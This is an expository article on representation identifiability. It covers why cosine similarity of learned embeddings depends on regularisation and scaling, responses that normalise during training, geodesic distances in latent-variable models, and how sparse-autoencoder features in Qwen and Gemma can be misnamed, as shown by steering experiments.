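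The regulariser, the penalty that training adds to discourage large numbers, determines whether a dimension can be rescaled freely. Let X be the table of past interactions, B the matrix of item codes and XA the matrix of user codes. The first penalty that Steck and colleagues consider is λ‖AB^⊤‖², the sum of the squared entries of AB^⊤ times a constant λ. Multiplying a column of B by 3 and dividing the same column of A by 3 doesn't change AB^⊤, so the penalty leaves the scaling free. In linear models, this penalty is equivalent to randomly hiding inputs during training, and models trained with it often predict new data better than models trained with separate penalties. A model can therefore predict better even though the cosine similarities between its codes are less meaningful.

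The second penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), applies to users and items separately, much like weight decay in deep learning, and removes the freedom to rescale each axis. Suppose there is also a second user, (6, −2). On the first axis, the squared entries add up to 72 for the users and 2 for the items. Multiplying the items by t and dividing the users by t makes the penalty on that axis λ(72/t² + 2t²), which is smallest at t² = 6. On the second axis, the penalty is λ(8/t² + 2t²), which is smallest at t² = 2. The items therefore become (√6, √2) and (√6, −√2), and their cosine is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Only rotations and reflections remain free, and these don't change angles.

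The value 0.5 is unique, but it depends on the users and the strength of the penalty, λ, as well as on the items. Different users would give a different balance between the axes, and the penalty also shrinks the predictions. Applying the formula of Steck and colleagues to the scores (8, 4) and (4, 8) gives a cosine of 8/(16 − 2λ). This is about 0.5 when λ is close to zero, 0.67 when λ is 2, and approaches 1 as λ approaches 4, where the second axis disappears. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines are the ones that best match people's idea of similarity.

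One proposed remedy is to compute cosines on the predicted scores instead of the codes. The two users in the example have predicted scores of (8, 4) and (4, 8), whose cosine is 0.8 however the learned dimensions are scaled. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) likewise recommends, for neural networks in general, analysing quantities that the free transformations leave unchanged.

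### The reply: normalise during training

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the mismatch between training on dot products and then measuring angles. Scaling the codes to length 1 after training doesn't help, since (3, 1) and (3, −1) still have a cosine of 0.8. Bouhsine recommends keeping every item at length 1 throughout training, and says the axes then can't be rescaled, because that would change the length of at least one item.

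Requiring every item to have length 1 does not fix the scale of each axis without a further condition. Take the items (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiply the first axis by √1.8 and the second by √0.2. The squared entries of both items change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, so both items still have length 1, but their cosine is now 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Dividing the users' entries by the same factors keeps every prediction the same. Bouhsine correctly shows that the changes in an item's squared entries must add up to zero, but then wrongly concludes that each change must be zero, when in this example they are 0.4 and −0.4.

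More varied items remove this freedom. Adding (0.6, 0.8) is enough, because the same factors would change its squared length from 1 to 0.776. In general, the items' squared entries must vary enough that no rescaling keeps all the lengths at 1.

The unit lengths have to exclude every transformation except rotations and reflections, not just rescaling of the axes, because a loss that depends only on the predicted scores allows any invertible matrix, including those that mix the axes. In k dimensions, a symmetric matrix with k(k + 1)/2 free entries describes how a linear map changes lengths, and each item supplies one equation for those entries. Two dimensions therefore need at least three items, and 50 dimensions need at least 1,275. The simulated catalogue of Steck and colleagues had 1,000 items and 50 dimensions, so unit-length items alone could not have fixed its cosines. Bouhsine's advice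 should work for large and varied catalogues, which supply many more equations than unknowns.

Fixing the cosines does not give an individual dimension a meaning. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (Zhao and Li, 2026) studies models that score a pair of inputs by the dot product of their codes, including CLIP, which matches images with captions. If both codes have length 1, any rotation applied to both leaves every score unchanged, so the individual coordinates are arbitrary. Under some conditions on the data, requiring the codes to be nonnegative can leave only the order and positive scale of the coordinates undetermined. A form of whitening that makes the entries of both codes uncorrelated leaves only their order and sign undetermined, provided that the components of the scoring function all differ in strength.

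Zhao and Li compared seven schemes on synthetic data. Strict whitening recovered the true components perfectly, with an alignment score of 1, while the other schemes scored between 0.42 and 0.65. Nonnegative codes did poorly partly because they couldn't represent the negatively correlated components.

### Is the ambiguity harmless?

Many researchers regard the unknown order and scale as a minor nuisance. Joshi and colleagues call them "benign indeterminacies" in their paper on sparse shift autoencoders. There is a good case for this view, since each dimension still tracks a single hidden quantity, the code contains the same information, and one constant per dimension converts it to the original units. An ordinary linear regression on the code makes the same predictions in any units, because its weights adjust.

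Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, so its predictions depend on the unit of a learned dimension. Suppose we want to predict the red ball's height, measured from its mean and with a standard deviation of 1 metre, from a learned dimension equal to c times that height in metres. With a penalty of strength 1, ridge regression minimises (1 − wc)² + w² over the weight w, and its prediction is c²/(c² + 1) times the true height. The prediction is half the true height if the dimension is in metres (c = 1) and 99.99 per cent of it if the dimension is in centimetres (c = 100). With several dimensions, ridge regression therefore shrinks the contributions of those with small numerical values most.

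Clustering by distance has the same problem. Suppose three pictures have the codes (1, 3), (1, 6) and (3, 3). The first picture is 3 from the second and 2 from the third, so a method that joins the closest pair will group the first and third. If the red ball's height is in centimetres, the codes become (100, 3), (100, 6) and (300, 3). The first picture is still 3 from the second but 200 from the third, so the method will group the first and second.

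Training methods can also depend on scale. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the encoder and decoder weights of an SAE. If the decoder directions must have length 1, the squared decoder weights always add up to the same total, so the penalty affects only the encoder, and the same penalty strength can have a different effect than it would without this constraint. Joshi and colleagues describe suitable normalisation as crucial for their L1 penalty.

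By Xi and Bloem-Reddy's test, the ambiguity is harmless only for some uses. Reordering the dimensions is harmless for all the methods above. Rescaling them is harmless for unpenalised regression, but not for ridge regression or distance-based clustering unless the researcher standardises the dimensions first, which makes the result depend on the spread of the dataset.

### Distances instead of coordinates

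*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy, Xi, Bloem-Reddy and colleagues, 2025) identifies distances and angles between latent points instead of the coordinates themselves. The approach requires no labels and no change to training.

The length of a path between two codes is defined as the length of the path through data space obtained by decoding every point along it. The geodesic distance between the codes is the length of the shortest such path. If two models have decoders f_a and f_b that can produce exactly the same set of images, the map from the first code to the second is f_b⁻¹∘f_a. A path in the first code and its counterpart in the second decode to the same images, so they have the same length.

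If J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, a small step v in the code changes the image by Jv. An invertible linear change of code A turns v into Av and J into JA⁻¹, so the change in the image is still Jv. Distances, angles and volumes measured in the image therefore stay the same even when A mixes the dimensions, although mixing invalidates every claim in the table above about a single dimension. The same holds for smooth nonlinear changes of code, where A is the matrix of derivatives at each point.

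The theorem assumes that the decoder is smooth and one-to-one, that its Jacobian has full column rank everywhere, that the codes fill a closed, bounded region, and that all the decoders produce the same set of outputs. Syrota and colleagues also prove that straight-line distances between codes can be identified only if that set has zero curvature.

The method was tested on 30 models trained from different random starting points, using the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, variation was measured as the standard deviation of the distance across models divided by its mean. Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line ones, both for handwritten digits, where the model met all the assumptions, and for photographs of faces, where the decoder might not have been one-to-one.

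The method still needs a convention for measuring differences, but between images instead of codes. If the measure adds up differences between pixels, moving a large, bright ball by a metre counts for more than moving a small, dim one. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with units, which makes this choice easier and more transparent than choosing units for a latent code. Each distance also requires its own numerical search for the shortest path, which is far slower than subtracting two codes. The geometry doesn't single out any axes, so it can show that two pictures are far apart without showing which ball moved.

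### A stable axis with the wrong name

Invariance gives a claim a definite truth value, but the claim can still be false. Researchers usually name an SAE feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. Reordering and rescaling the features doesn't change which texts those are, so it doesn't correct a wrong name. A feature that reappears in almost every training run can receive the same wrong name each time.

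The texts that activate a dimension most strongly may have little in common. In their work on steering strength, Joshi and colleagues show a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder feature that responds to fish-spawning areas, transmission lines, alimony payments and alarm clocks. A name based on any one of these would miss the others.

The texts that activate a feature most strongly can suggest a misleading name for it, even when they are coherent as a set. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose top texts were disclaimers in which the model describes itself as an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity included such a disclaimer. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, strengthening it should have kept them. Instead, at a strength of 500, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of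 the answers were fully coherent, and at 1,000 the disclaimers had vanished. Steering a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B at a strength of −200 made the model speak as a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent. The researchers then screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further coherent switches. However, the text had usually broken down by the time the style changed, so the screen can't show how common such features are.

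Testing one feature at a time can hide part of what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in Qwen that all seemed to concern philosophical reflection. Suppressing any one left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three together turned these texts into grammatical skeletons filled with placeholders. A strict detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 such texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers added random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. The single-feature results don't depend on the order or units of the SAE's features, but they gave no sign that the model needed these features to write a recipe.
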